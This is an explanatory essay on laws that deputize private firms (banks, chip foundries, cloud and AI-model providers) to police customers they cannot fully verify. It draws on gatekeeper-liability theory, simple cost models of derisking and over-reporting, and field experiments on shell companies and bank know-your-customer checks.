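# Making private firms police customers they cannot verify: banks, chip foundries, cloud and AI providers

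## What it means to make a private firm an enforcer

Third-party enforcement makes one private party legally responsible for another's wrongdoing. Banking is the best-known example. A US bank must identify its customers and report suspicious transactions to the government, and it can face heavy penalties if it doesn't. Governments have since placed similar duties on companies that make advanced chips, and have tried to extend them to companies that rent out computing power. In each case the firm sees only part of what its customers do.

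A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, cannot see whose server a chip ends up in after it ships. In October 2024 the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), warned the US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have gone to a restricted entity or into such an entity's product. TSMC silicon had reached Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions, through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). TSMC told shareholders in its *2024 Annual Report* that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses its chips. It also warned them that a breach of export rules could have consequences ranging from fines and lost permits to a halt in production.

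A deputized firm is a private firm that the law makes responsible for detecting, reporting or preventing wrongdoing by its customers. The term is a loose metaphor, because the firm gets no badge or salary, as a sheriff's deputy would, and faces a penalty for doing the job badly.

### Refusing and reporting

The standard analysis is *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. It asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the wrong. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. One version of this liability, which he called gatekeeper liability, penalizes private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An auditor can act as a gatekeeper by refusing to sign a company's accounts, because a publicly traded company cannot file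 its annual report without the signature.

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who can stop a wrong by refusing service, from whistleblowers, who report what they have seen to authorities that may or may not act. Refusal works immediately and without officials, but only if the wrongdoer cannot get the same service elsewhere. A report can still be useful after the customer has left, provided somebody reads it. Reporting also requires less certainty. As Gadinis emphasizes in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, banks must report suspicions that fall far short of proof. A bank that closed accounts on the same evidence would shut out many innocent people.

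Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, uses "gatekeeper" broadly, counting whistleblowing as one of the roles a gatekeeper can play, along with the "bouncer", who turns people away on simple criteria, and the "chaperone", who knows a client well enough to monitor and steer what the client does. A narrower definition is more helpful for comparing legal regimes, in which a gatekeeper is a deputized firm that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Many firms have to both report and withhold service, as banks do when they file reports and close accounts.

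Kraakman thought the law should conscript gatekeepers only under four conditions, which Zittrain quotes. The misconduct must be serious and of a kind that practicable penalties cannot deter. The gatekeeper must lack enough private reason to police it already. It must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer might turn to. And legal rules must be able to induce it to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, since a firm that starts policing its customers damages its relations with the honest ones.

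Foundries seem to meet all of these conditions except the last. A buyer in another country may be beyond the reach of US courts, the foundry earns money on every order it fills, and few other foundries can make the most advanced chips. But no penalty can induce a foundry to detect, at reasonable cost, what happens three sales later in a data centre it has never heard of.

### The new gatekeepers

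For a long time the literature on gatekeepers dealt mostly with professionals at the edge of the economy, such as accountants, lawyers and certifiers. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, drew attention to the largest US companies, which regulators had started to use as police, and called them "enforcer-firms". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and privacy, put Facebook under an order that covered the security practices of its outside service providers. The Environmental Protection Agency had BP audit its offshore contractors. The Food and Drug Administration expects Pfizer to make sure that its suppliers and outside laboratories follow the agency's rules. An enforcer-firm must typically write contracts that let it inspect the other business, and must pressure or punish that business when an inspection finds a violation.

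Van Loo distinguishes these mandates from two weaker arrangements. In the first, firms police others without any law requiring or encouraging it, as when Walmart imposes recycling requirements on its vendors. In the second, the law encourages the policing without requiring it. For example, a drug company that is liable for its supplier's violations has good reason to audit the supplier.

On his account, an enforcer-firm is powerful because the firms it polices depend on it. The FTC's order also required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its approval, and Facebook could then have hired a different auditor. Facebook has more leverage over app developers, because a developer it drops may have no business left.

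That argument applies only partly to banks, foundries and sellers of computing. Van Loo's enforcer-firm is usually the client of the business it polices, or at least a crucial partner. A bank or a foundry polices the people who pay it and loses the sale when it refuses one, so it has the same conflict of interest as the old auditor. It resembles the enforcer-firm only where it controls something its customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. TSMC largely does, but a bank in a town with six other banks does not, unless all seven apply the same checks.

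One of Van Loo's banking cases also shows how an outside company can adapt when its monitor sees only part of what it does. Citibank had hired a telemarketing company and reviewed recordings of its calls. Citibank followed its review procedure but missed the misconduct, because the telemarketers knew which calls it would review and used a misleading sales script only on the others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Citibank to reform its oversight and pay a $35 million penalty.

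### Why governments hand over the work

The simplest reason to make a firm an enforcer is that it already has the customer's application, payment record and correspondence, and understands its own product better than an inspector would. Van Loo thinks this advantage is strongest for conduct closely tied to the firm's own dealings with the other party, and weaker for other conduct. He notes that banks have found it extremely hard to monitor outside suppliers of complex AI services such as chatbots and fraud detection.

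A firm can also act quickly by refusing to deal with a customer. Government has wider powers, including fines and prosecution, but they are slow and work badly against someone abroad or hidden behind a shell company. As Kraakman noted, refusal is weak when the customer can go to another supplier.

Van Loo points out that these duties make a firm do unpaid public work outside its ordinary business. Gadinis reports that JPMorgan Chase, after a $2.6 billion penalty, hired 8,000 people in 2014 just to improve its compliance with anti-money-laundering law. Goldman Sachs more than tripled its compliance staff between 2004 and 2016, to about 950 people, while the CFPB, by Van Loo's count, had 416 people to examine Goldman, Citibank and many other large banks. A legislature that conscripts even a fraction of those private departments gains a workforce that a budget committee would never fund. Shareholders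 and customers, including honest customers, bear the cost.

None of this proves that the arrangement works better than the alternatives. Tuch argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to wrongdoers' direct liability deters misconduct at lower cost than other regimes would, and that this is very hard to show. He still supports some extensions of it. Van Loo declines to endorse the enforcer-firm because he considers it too new and too little studied.

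Apart from cost, he objects that conscripted enforcement lacks the public consultation of ordinary rulemaking and that courts are unlikely to overturn it. People can generally demand reasons and appeal when an agency punishes them, but may get a form letter when a bank turns them away.

Private enforcers also have difficulty getting candid answers, because customers guard information that a supplier could use against them. Van Loo observes that Amazon has a reputation for studying the outside businesses it works with and then taking their products or services in-house. An AI start-up might similarly hesitate to explain its plans to a cloud provider that sells its own AI models. It would tell a government inspector more readily, since the inspector is not a competitor.

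### Four facts a rule may demand

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and, in some regimes, what the customer intends to do. The checks vary widely in how much a firm must learn. A rule may require a firm to establish any of four facts, which can be ranked fairly consistently by difficulty.

A firm can check a customer's name before the first sale by using documents that a public authority issued, such as a person's passport or a company's registration. Some customers use forged documents or borrowed identities, but the firm at least has a record to check the name against.

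A company's beneficial owner is the real person who owns or controls it. The company's papers may instead name a lawyer, or a company in another country with papers of its own. This lets corrupt officials hide wealth behind anonymous companies. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Applying Anti-Money Laundering Reporting Obligations on Lawyers* discusses this practice alongside proposals to make the agents who set up companies verify the real owners. Without a reliable register of owners, a firm depends heavily on what the customer chooses to declare.

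A firm made to enforce rules has to know what its customer does with the service. Export control lawyers distinguish the end use, meaning what someone finally uses a product or service for, from the end user, the party who uses it. Documents collected when a customer signs up reveal little about either, so the firm has to monitor the customer's activity. Whether it can depends on where that activity takes place. A bank can monitor payments because they cross its own books. A cloud provider keeps the rented server in its own building but may have promised not to look inside.

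A firm has no further contact with what it sold once the customer resells the chip, withdraws the money in cash, or copies a trained model to a machine in another country. The firm can ask the customer for a promise, and perhaps for the names of the next buyers, but this evidence comes from the customer, who may be the wrongdoer.

A firm can check the easy facts correctly and still fail to achieve the rule's purpose. An intermediary with a genuine name, owners and order can pass every identity check and then send the goods on to a sanctioned company. Someone planning evasion will put effort into the facts that the firm can check.

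### What each kind of firm can see

Banks in the United States answer to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the anti-money-laundering rules. A bank can establish a customer's name and ask a company who its beneficial owners are, though it often has to take the answer largely on trust. It can see unusually well how customers use their accounts because it processes the payments itself, and it must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the government when a transaction looks suspicious. But it rarely sees the crime itself. A restaurant's deposits look much the same whether the cash came from dinners or from drugs, and once the money moves to another bank, that bank holds the records of where it goes next.

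Foundries fall under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, few enough customers that it can know their names and look into their ownership. It also holds the design of every chip it makes, which reveals a good deal about what the chip can do but not where it will go. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule under which foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless specific evidence shows otherwise, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, one way to overcome the presumption is for the chip's designer to fill in a form on its vetting of end users, which the foundry relays to BIS without having gathered the information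 itself.

Cloud providers rent out computers that stay in their own buildings. They know the account holder and the bill, and they can measure how much computing power a customer uses and for how long, but they do not ordinarily see what the customer is computing. A US rule of January 2025 included a "red flag", a warning sign that should prompt a company to ask questions, for providers whose customers might train an AI model and send it abroad. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if the export required one. A customer with bad intentions could easily have given a false answer.

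Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, typically run the models on servers they own or rent and answer requests that customers send over the internet. Much of their policing began as the voluntary kind Van Loo describes, and they wrote usage policies and closed accounts under them before any law required it. They can read the requests and replies, so they see more of how customers use their product than a foundry or cloud provider does. But they may know little about who a customer is, sometimes only an email address and a payment card, and when a customer builds an app on the model, they have no direct contact with the app's users. They also don't see what anyone does with an answer afterwards. A request to find the weak points in a piece of network software may come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone planning to break in, and the two requests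 can be identical.

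## How liability shapes the choice to serve, report or refuse

A firm that cannot tell honest customers from dishonest ones must still decide whether to do business with them. Its decision depends heavily on its legal liability if it guesses wrong, as a simple model can show.

Suppose a firm earns a margin of m on a typical customer in some category, such as money-transfer shops, and spends c on checking that customer. A share p of the category are wrongdoers. When the firm serves a wrongdoer, d is the chance that the authorities find the violation and punish the firm, and F is the penalty. On average each customer then costs the firm p × d × F in penalties, and the category is worth serving only if

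m − c > p·d·F

Suppose a firm spends nothing on checks, earns $500 per customer, and has a 20% chance (d) of a $1 million penalty (F) for each wrongdoer it serves. The expected penalty is $200,000 per wrongdoer, so the firm breaks even when one customer in 400 is a wrongdoer. If one in a thousand is, the expected penalty is $200 per customer and the firm serves the whole category. If five in a thousand are, it is $1,000 and the firm refuses them all, including the 99.5% who have done nothing wrong. Refusing a whole category like this is called derisking.

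The break-even share of wrongdoers falls as the margin on each customer shrinks. A firm stops serving a customer who brings in only $50 once one in 4,000 customers in the category is a wrongdoer, so it drops small customers first even if they are as honest as large ones. Doubling the penalty halves the share of wrongdoers that the firm will tolerate. This arithmetic assumes that the firm cares only about averages, and a firm that could lose its licence over a single case would probably be more cautious.

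### What a check can sort out

A check gives the firm a limited ability to judge customers individually. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 customers are wrongdoers, and the check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alerts are right. Even though the check is fairly good, most of its alerts are false because honest customers outnumber wrongdoers by 999 to one.

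The firm still gains from the check. Without it, 100 wrongdoers cost the firm an expected $20 million in penalties. If the firm refuses everyone the check flags, ten wrongdoers remain and expected penalties fall to $2 million, but it loses about $2.5 million in margin. The firm would therefore pay up to about $155 per customer for the check.

The firm could also take a second look at each flagged customer before refusing. Even a perfect second look would save the firm only its $500 margin on each honest customer, so the firm would pay no more than about $490 per alert. If losing the service costs each honest customer a further $2,000, the second look is worth about $2,450 per alert to the firm and its customers together, but the firm will still skip any that costs more than $490. Honest customers then lose about $10 million in total, which does not appear in the firm's accounts.

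*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) bases a theory of internet companies' liability on this gap. Its example is a website of photographs, each worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright, and the owner must pay 1,000 for each infringing photograph left online. Two filters are available, each costing 20 per photograph. Filter A removes half of the infringing photographs and no lawful ones. Filter B removes 60% of the infringing photographs but also a tenth of the lawful ones.

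| Filter | Net value per photograph to an owner who runs her own server | Cost per photograph to a hosting company that charges a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A | 120 | 70 |
| B | 110 | 60 |

The owner would choose A, which is also best for society, but the hosting company would choose B because it earns the same fee whether or not a lawful photograph stays up.

In principle the owner and the host could strike a deal, since moving from B to A gains the owner 20 and costs the host only 10. Hamdani gives three reasons why they usually don't. First, customers can rarely see how a firm screens them. Microsoft's Hotmail service, for example, blocked some outgoing messages for months before its users found out. Second, a firm that promises light monitoring in its contract gives future plaintiffs evidence against it. Third, two US statutes largely protect internet companies from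 suits over wrongful removal, so the customer has little to bargain with.

How a firm charges its customers affects how it polices them. An auction site that takes a commission loses money on every lawful item it removes, so its policing is closer to what its sellers want. A university that gives students free internet access loses almost nothing by blocking a site. Hamdani would therefore apply strict liability with reduced penalties to firms that share in their customers' revenue. For other firms, lawmakers could regulate the contract between firm and customer so that the two can bargain, or a regulator or court could decide how much monitoring is enough.

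Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, would instead change the size of the damages. In their example, a bad actor's content does 40 of harm to outsiders, gives users 15 of benefit and earns the platform 30. The benefits total 45, so society is better off if the content stays up. A platform that has to pay the full 40 would lose 10 by hosting the content, so it takes it down. If the damages are 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, the platform keeps it up. This depends on courts being able to estimate what a service is worth to people who are not in the courtroom, and Spier and Van Loo accept that the estimates would be imprecise.

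### Strict liability, knowledge and safe harbours

The formula so far describes strict liability, under which a firm pays for a violation however careful it was. Economists often favour strict liability for those who do harm directly, because they get all the benefit of their conduct and so ought to bear all its cost. A deputized firm gets only part of the benefit, and when it cannot check customers well, refusing them is its surest protection.

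A liable firm could also raise its prices. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that serves both safe and harmful firms. If the harmful firms gain less from the platform than the safe ones do, a higher price drives them away. If they gain more, a higher price drives away the safe firms first, and the platform has to find and block the harmful ones itself. The second case probably fits export controls better, since a sanctioned company with no other source of advanced chips will outbid most honest buyers. Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful firms can pay for the harm themselves, but useful if they can't. Even then, the best penalty may be smaller than the harm those firms can't pay for, because full liability can lead to excessive checking.

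Under a knowledge standard, a firm breaks the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. Suppose prosecutors can prove knowledge in one in ten of the violations they discover. The expected penalty in the riskier category, where five customers in a thousand are wrongdoers, then falls from $1,000 to $100. The firm resumes serving that category, which greatly benefits the honest customers in it.

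In the example with 100,000 customers, a firm that never checks now faces expected penalties of $2 million. One that checks and refuses everyone flagged pays about $200,000 in penalties and loses $2.5 million in margin, so the firm does better by not checking, even if the check is free. It could check and keep the flagged customers, but the alerts in its files would then be proof that it knew.

The "reason to know" standard is meant to close this gap by letting a court treat an ignored warning sign as knowledge. It helps only to the extent that someone has defined what counts as a warning sign. Copyright law has such a provision, but the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, complains that online services still have little incentive to deter piracy because they can earn money from infringing material until a rights holder sends a notice.

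Courts have sometimes discouraged firms from policing their users by penalizing those that tried. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's defamatory post because the company exercised some editorial control over what users wrote. Spier and Van Loo object that if past precautions count against a firm, doing nothing becomes a defence. They would have courts ask what the firm was technically and financially able to prevent. In 1996 Congress instead gave platforms broad immunity for what their users post, through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

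A safe harbour protects a firm that followed a set procedure, whatever the customer did. F is zero for such a firm, so it serves anyone whose margin covers the cost of the procedure, regardless of the share of wrongdoers. Of the three rules, this is the best for honest customers in a risky category, but it gives the firm no reason to do anything the procedure leaves out. Suppose the official procedure costs $20 per customer and catches 30 of the 100 wrongdoers, while a better one costs $25 and catches 90. Leaving false alerts aside, a strictly liable firm would spend the extra $500,000 to save $12 million in expected penalties. A firm inside the safe harbour would keep the $500,000. If the required steps are easy to document and hard to do well, firms are likely to comply only on paper.

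A procedure can also cause refusals if it protects a firm from liability for removing material. In *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024) model a platform whose filter sometimes removes lawful material. They conclude that taking content down promptly after a complaint should no longer be enough to protect a platform from liability. They also propose giving copyright owners a reason to consider whether a use is lawful before complaining.

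Under negligence, an intermediate rule, a court decides afterwards whether the firm's precautions were reasonable. Spier and Van Loo expect it to cause less over-blocking and fewer lawsuits than strict liability, but each suit takes longer because the court has to work out what the firm did and what it should have done. They cite a formal model by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang in which both rules can lead platforms to remove too much content.

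### Crying wolf

A firm with a duty to report can file a report and keep the customer. Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time and removes the risk of a penalty. With d and F as before, the firm will report any customer with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being a wrongdoer. It pays no penalty for reporting an innocent person. A US bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

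Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled how liability affects the information the government gets from banks. In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. It can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot carry everything the bank knows, and then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting a legal transaction.

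To illustrate the result with numbers in his equations, suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right nine times in ten, monitoring costs $20 and a report costs $100. Suppose also that investigation is expensive enough that, when reports are informative, the government finds the truth in 37% of reported transactions and 0.5% of the others.

In Takáts's model, the bank does not monitor if the fine is under about $77,000. Between $77,000 and about $680,000, the model has no stable outcome in which the bank sticks to one policy. Between about $680,000 and $17.8 million, the bank monitors and reports only suspicious transactions, which are 11% of the total. About 8% of those reports concern real laundering, and the government prosecutes roughly a third of all laundering. Above $17.8 million, the bank reports every transaction. Only 1% of reports then concern laundering,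 and the government prosecutes less than 5% of all laundering, the same share as if the bank had never monitored. A very high fine is therefore worse than none, because society also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

The upper limit on a useful fine is the cost of filing a report, divided by the chance that the government will later prove a clean-looking transaction was laundering. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the limit would fall from $17.8 million to $1.8 million, and a fine that had worked well could produce a flood of reports. More serious crime also lowers the limit, because the government investigates harder and an unreported transaction becomes riskier for the bank. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, but the United States raised them after the attacks of September 2001.

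His simplest remedy is lower fines. He also suggests a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so that a bank pays for diluting other banks' reports. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without taxing banks overall. Only the fee charges for a false alert, but it would also charge a small bank for a tip that turned out to be good.

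The American evidence is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004 and banks filed far more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions had already peaked in 1999. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

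The Italian evidence is mixed. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) finds that false reports probably increased after Italy told banks in 2009 to judge risk themselves instead of using fixed criteria. It suggests that banks also missed less laundering, but this is inferred from a model rather than observed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This evidence is more direct because the researchers had data on the quality of each bank's reports. It does not refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure improves reporting until fines pass the upper limit. Italian banks may have been below that limit.

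### Reporting what the firm already knows

Income tax shows how well third-party enforcement can work. Employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat? Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authority picked at random for a thorough audit. Taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, evasion was small overall. The researchers attribute the low rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

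The audits were random, but taxpayers were not randomly assigned to have their income reported by others, so people with self-reported income may differ from wage earners in other ways. Audits are also less likely to uncover cash that left no record, so the true gap may be wider. In an early version of the study, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez note that US tax data show the same pattern.

In terms of the model, reporting wages is unusually easy for an employer. It knows the exact wage because it paid it, so a check costs almost nothing and produces few false alerts. It reports every employee, so it doesn't have to decide who looks suspicious, and nobody loses a job for being reported. The tax authority can also compare the employer's figure with the worker's own return.

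US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and an inspector can easily check afterwards whether they did. Launderers respond by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. Employees can't do this with their wages, because the employer sees the full amount.

Wage reporting plainly meets Kraakman's condition of detection at reasonable cost. Hamdani similarly would extend liability to a third party that can prevent the wrong cheaply when the wrongdoers are hard to identify or too poor to pay. He adds that making internet companies liable may be unjustified if they cannot detect what their users do. He also thinks they should not have to pay for harm they could not have prevented, because liability is meant to stop misconduct, not to shrink the service.

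### Reputation, competition and inspectors

The model treats each decision as a one-off risk of a fixed penalty. Real firms also have reputations and competitors, and they deal with the same regulators year after year. These factors can weaken the incentives, though not equally for every firm.

Hamdani doubts that competition reliably protects honest customers from firms that screen too harshly. Customers can leave such a firm, but they choose mostly on price and quality, and a firm that becomes known for lax screening attracts the people it least wants. Publicity may protect customers better. In 2000, about a third of 50 American universities in one survey had blocked Napster, the music-sharing service. After the press took an interest, universities refused the music industry's requests to block it. Competition protects customers least when every firm faces the same penalty. If one bank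 calculates that it should refuse a money-transfer shop, the next bank will probably reach the same conclusion.

Competition can also push firms to keep wrongdoers out when the victims are their own customers. In a 2023 version of their paper, Hua and Spier model two rival platforms. When a higher price would drive harmful firms away, competition strengthens the platforms' incentive to charge it, and liability may become unnecessary if the platforms are close substitutes. When harmful firms would pay the higher price anyway, competition makes no real difference to how hard the platforms look for them. Spier and Van Loo add that a platform has little commercial reason to protect people who never use it. The victims of money laundering or smuggled chips are seldom customers of the bank or the foundry.

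Repeated supervision may be the most useful of the three. An inspector who returns regularly can see and object to pointless reports and needless refusals as well as missed wrongdoers, while a court usually sees only the case that went wrong. The inspector also has to make clear that an honest mistake will not bring a ruinous penalty. Takáts noted that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had leaked its own memorandum to let banks know it had no zero-tolerance policy.

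Lawmakers could instead tie the penalty to what the firm earned. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) discusses a proposal by the law professor John Coffee to make gatekeepers other than lawyers strictly liable, up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. Because the penalty then shrinks with the customer, small customers are no longer the first to lose service. But the multiple has to be large to make the firm refuse risky customers. If the $500 in the running example is also the firm's annual revenue from the customer, a cap of ten times revenue limits the penalty to $5,000. The firm would still serve the riskier category, where its expected penalty is $5 per customer, and even the people its own check had flagged, where it is about $18 each. It would not start turning flagged customers away until the cap reached about 280 times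 revenue.

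## Checking identity, watching transactions and filing reports: banks

US banks have policed their customers for longer than foundries or cloud providers have. Their duties are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers, including banks, casinos and jewel dealers, send the government reports under the act, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

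To see how the duties fit together, suppose a company called Northgate Tile applies to a regional bank for a business account. Dana Cole, who signs as the owner, writes that Northgate imports floor tiles and will take in about $60,000 a month, mostly by transfer from building contractors. That may be true, or Northgate may be a front that turns drug cash into payments abroad, and the bank has to deal with the company without knowing which.

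### The company and its owner

The bank starts by collecting Northgate's name, address and taxpayer number and checking them against registration papers or a commercial database. This confirms little more than that the company exists, because US states have generally registered companies without asking who owns or controls them.

The beneficial-owner form is meant to fill that gap. Since 2018 FinCEN has required banks to ask a new company customer to name each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who runs it. The bank checks that these people exist, usually from a driver's licence or passport. It doesn't have to check that the named owners own the company, and it may rely on the form unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. If Dana Cole is a cousin whom the real owner pays to sign, her licence is genuine and the application passes. A company owned equally by five partners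 could lawfully name no owners, only the person who runs it.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

In 2012 the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported, in *Global Shell Games*, an experiment on how easily a dishonest customer could get a company that can't be traced to its owner. They posed as 21 consultants who wanted to set up a shell company. Shell companies, most of which are lawful, have a legal identity but no staff or trade of their own. The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients, asking what each charged and which identity documents it needed.

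Under the international anti-money-laundering standard, set by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF), authorities must be able to find the real owner of any company. The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for a notarized or certified copy of a government photo ID.

They varied the emails at random. The low-risk consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. One risky consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A second was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another version of the email offered extra money for confidentiality. The table gives the outcomes in the international sample as shares of all emails of each kind.

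| Customer | Emails | Company offered with no ID | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

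Across the whole study, firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identification at all. In an earlier exchange, one provider told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

Firms offered anonymous companies to the corrupt-looking official about as often as to the Norwegian. Findley and colleagues stress that firms asked such officials for certified documents less often, but most of that drop comes from firms that never replied. Among those that did, about a third asked for certified ID in both cases. The warning signs of corruption therefore seem to have made almost no difference, even though the standard calls for extra scrutiny. The terrorism profile did reduce offers of anonymous companies, mainly because more firms did not reply.

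The firms that did not reply were usually not being cautious, though. The researchers later wrote to firms that had ignored them, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that message too.

American firms did far worse. In a separate US sample, only ten of 1,722 firms (0.6%) asked for certified ID. But the United States did not license or regulate these firms, so the result mostly shows how firms behave when the law does not make them check identity. Several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without ID. On average, a customer would have had to approach 25 firms in tax havens to be offered a company without ID, 12 in developing countries and about eight in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), which used data on 1,639 firms in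 176 countries, also found firms in rich countries less compliant.

Mentioning the FATF standard or possible penalties under it in the emails had little effect. But when emails to American firms noted that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces disclosure, offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. That fits the liability model, if American firms thought the IRS was more likely than the FATF to punish them.

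The researchers never bought anything, so they saw only what firms asked for by email. A firm that asked for no documents might have required a passport before filing the papers, and a firm with a strict list of requirements might have waived them.

### Taking shell companies to the bank

The same team then tried to open bank accounts. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how the researchers set up 12 real companies and emailed about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that form companies and help them get accounts. Some companies were from the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles. Others were from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh, which suggested corruption, and a trust and a company from Pakistan suggested terrorism financing. Companies from Australia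 and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. The emails also gave annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished risky companies from safe ones, if at all, in how often they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The terrorism profile was again a partial exception and drew more non-replies and refusals. About a third of the replies that asked for further documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a hired representative's passport would apparently have been enough.

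The result fits poorly with the liability model. A bank that weighs its margin against its expected penalty should prefer a company with $30 million in revenue to one with $500,000, and a New Zealand company to a Pakistani one, but both differences had little effect on the banks' responses. Findley and colleagues think the banks may have followed habits and standard procedures. Bank staff may instead have ignored the revenue figure because anybody can type one into an email. The experiment tests only the first contact, so it cannot show how the same banks would have watched the accounts once money started to move.

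ICIJ also reports that banks tended to accept or reject the riskiest customers outright instead of investigating them. This fits the model, since an investigation can cost a bank more than the account is worth.

### The register banks did not get

Congress tried to give investigators and banks something better than the customer's word. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies were to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, starting in 2024. Banks hoped to use the register to check customers (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). By June 2026, Treasury had opened it to six law enforcement agencies (Government Accountability Office, *Illicit Finance*, 2026).

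FinCEN suspended US companies' duty to report their beneficial owners in March 2025 and ended it permanently in August 2026. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, and they have to name only their foreign owners. FinCEN will delete the information Americans had already filed. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old rule a burden on millions of law-abiding owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security.

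Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the statute by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and they have asked the court to stop the deletion in the meantime, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). The exemption remains in effect while the case continues.

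The register would have given banks only a limited check. Northgate would have filled in its own entry, so if it were a front company, it could have given FinCEN the same false name it gave the bank. No independent party, like the employers in the Danish tax study, would have contradicted it. Still, anyone who lied to FinCEN would have risked a federal offence, and the bank could have noticed if the customer gave the two of them different accounts. Without the register, the bank has only the form and its own searches.

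Banks must still ask customers who their owners are. FinCEN is preparing a new rule on how banks identify those owners, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026).

### The risk rating and the software

Once Northgate has an account, the bank rates its risk based on factors such as its line of business, the countries it trades with and how much cash it expects to handle. The rating decides how often staff review the account and how readily the software flags it. At this stage nearly everything the bank knows comes from the application. A launderer who understands this will choose a dull business and tell the bank to expect plenty of cash, so that the cash looks normal when it arrives.

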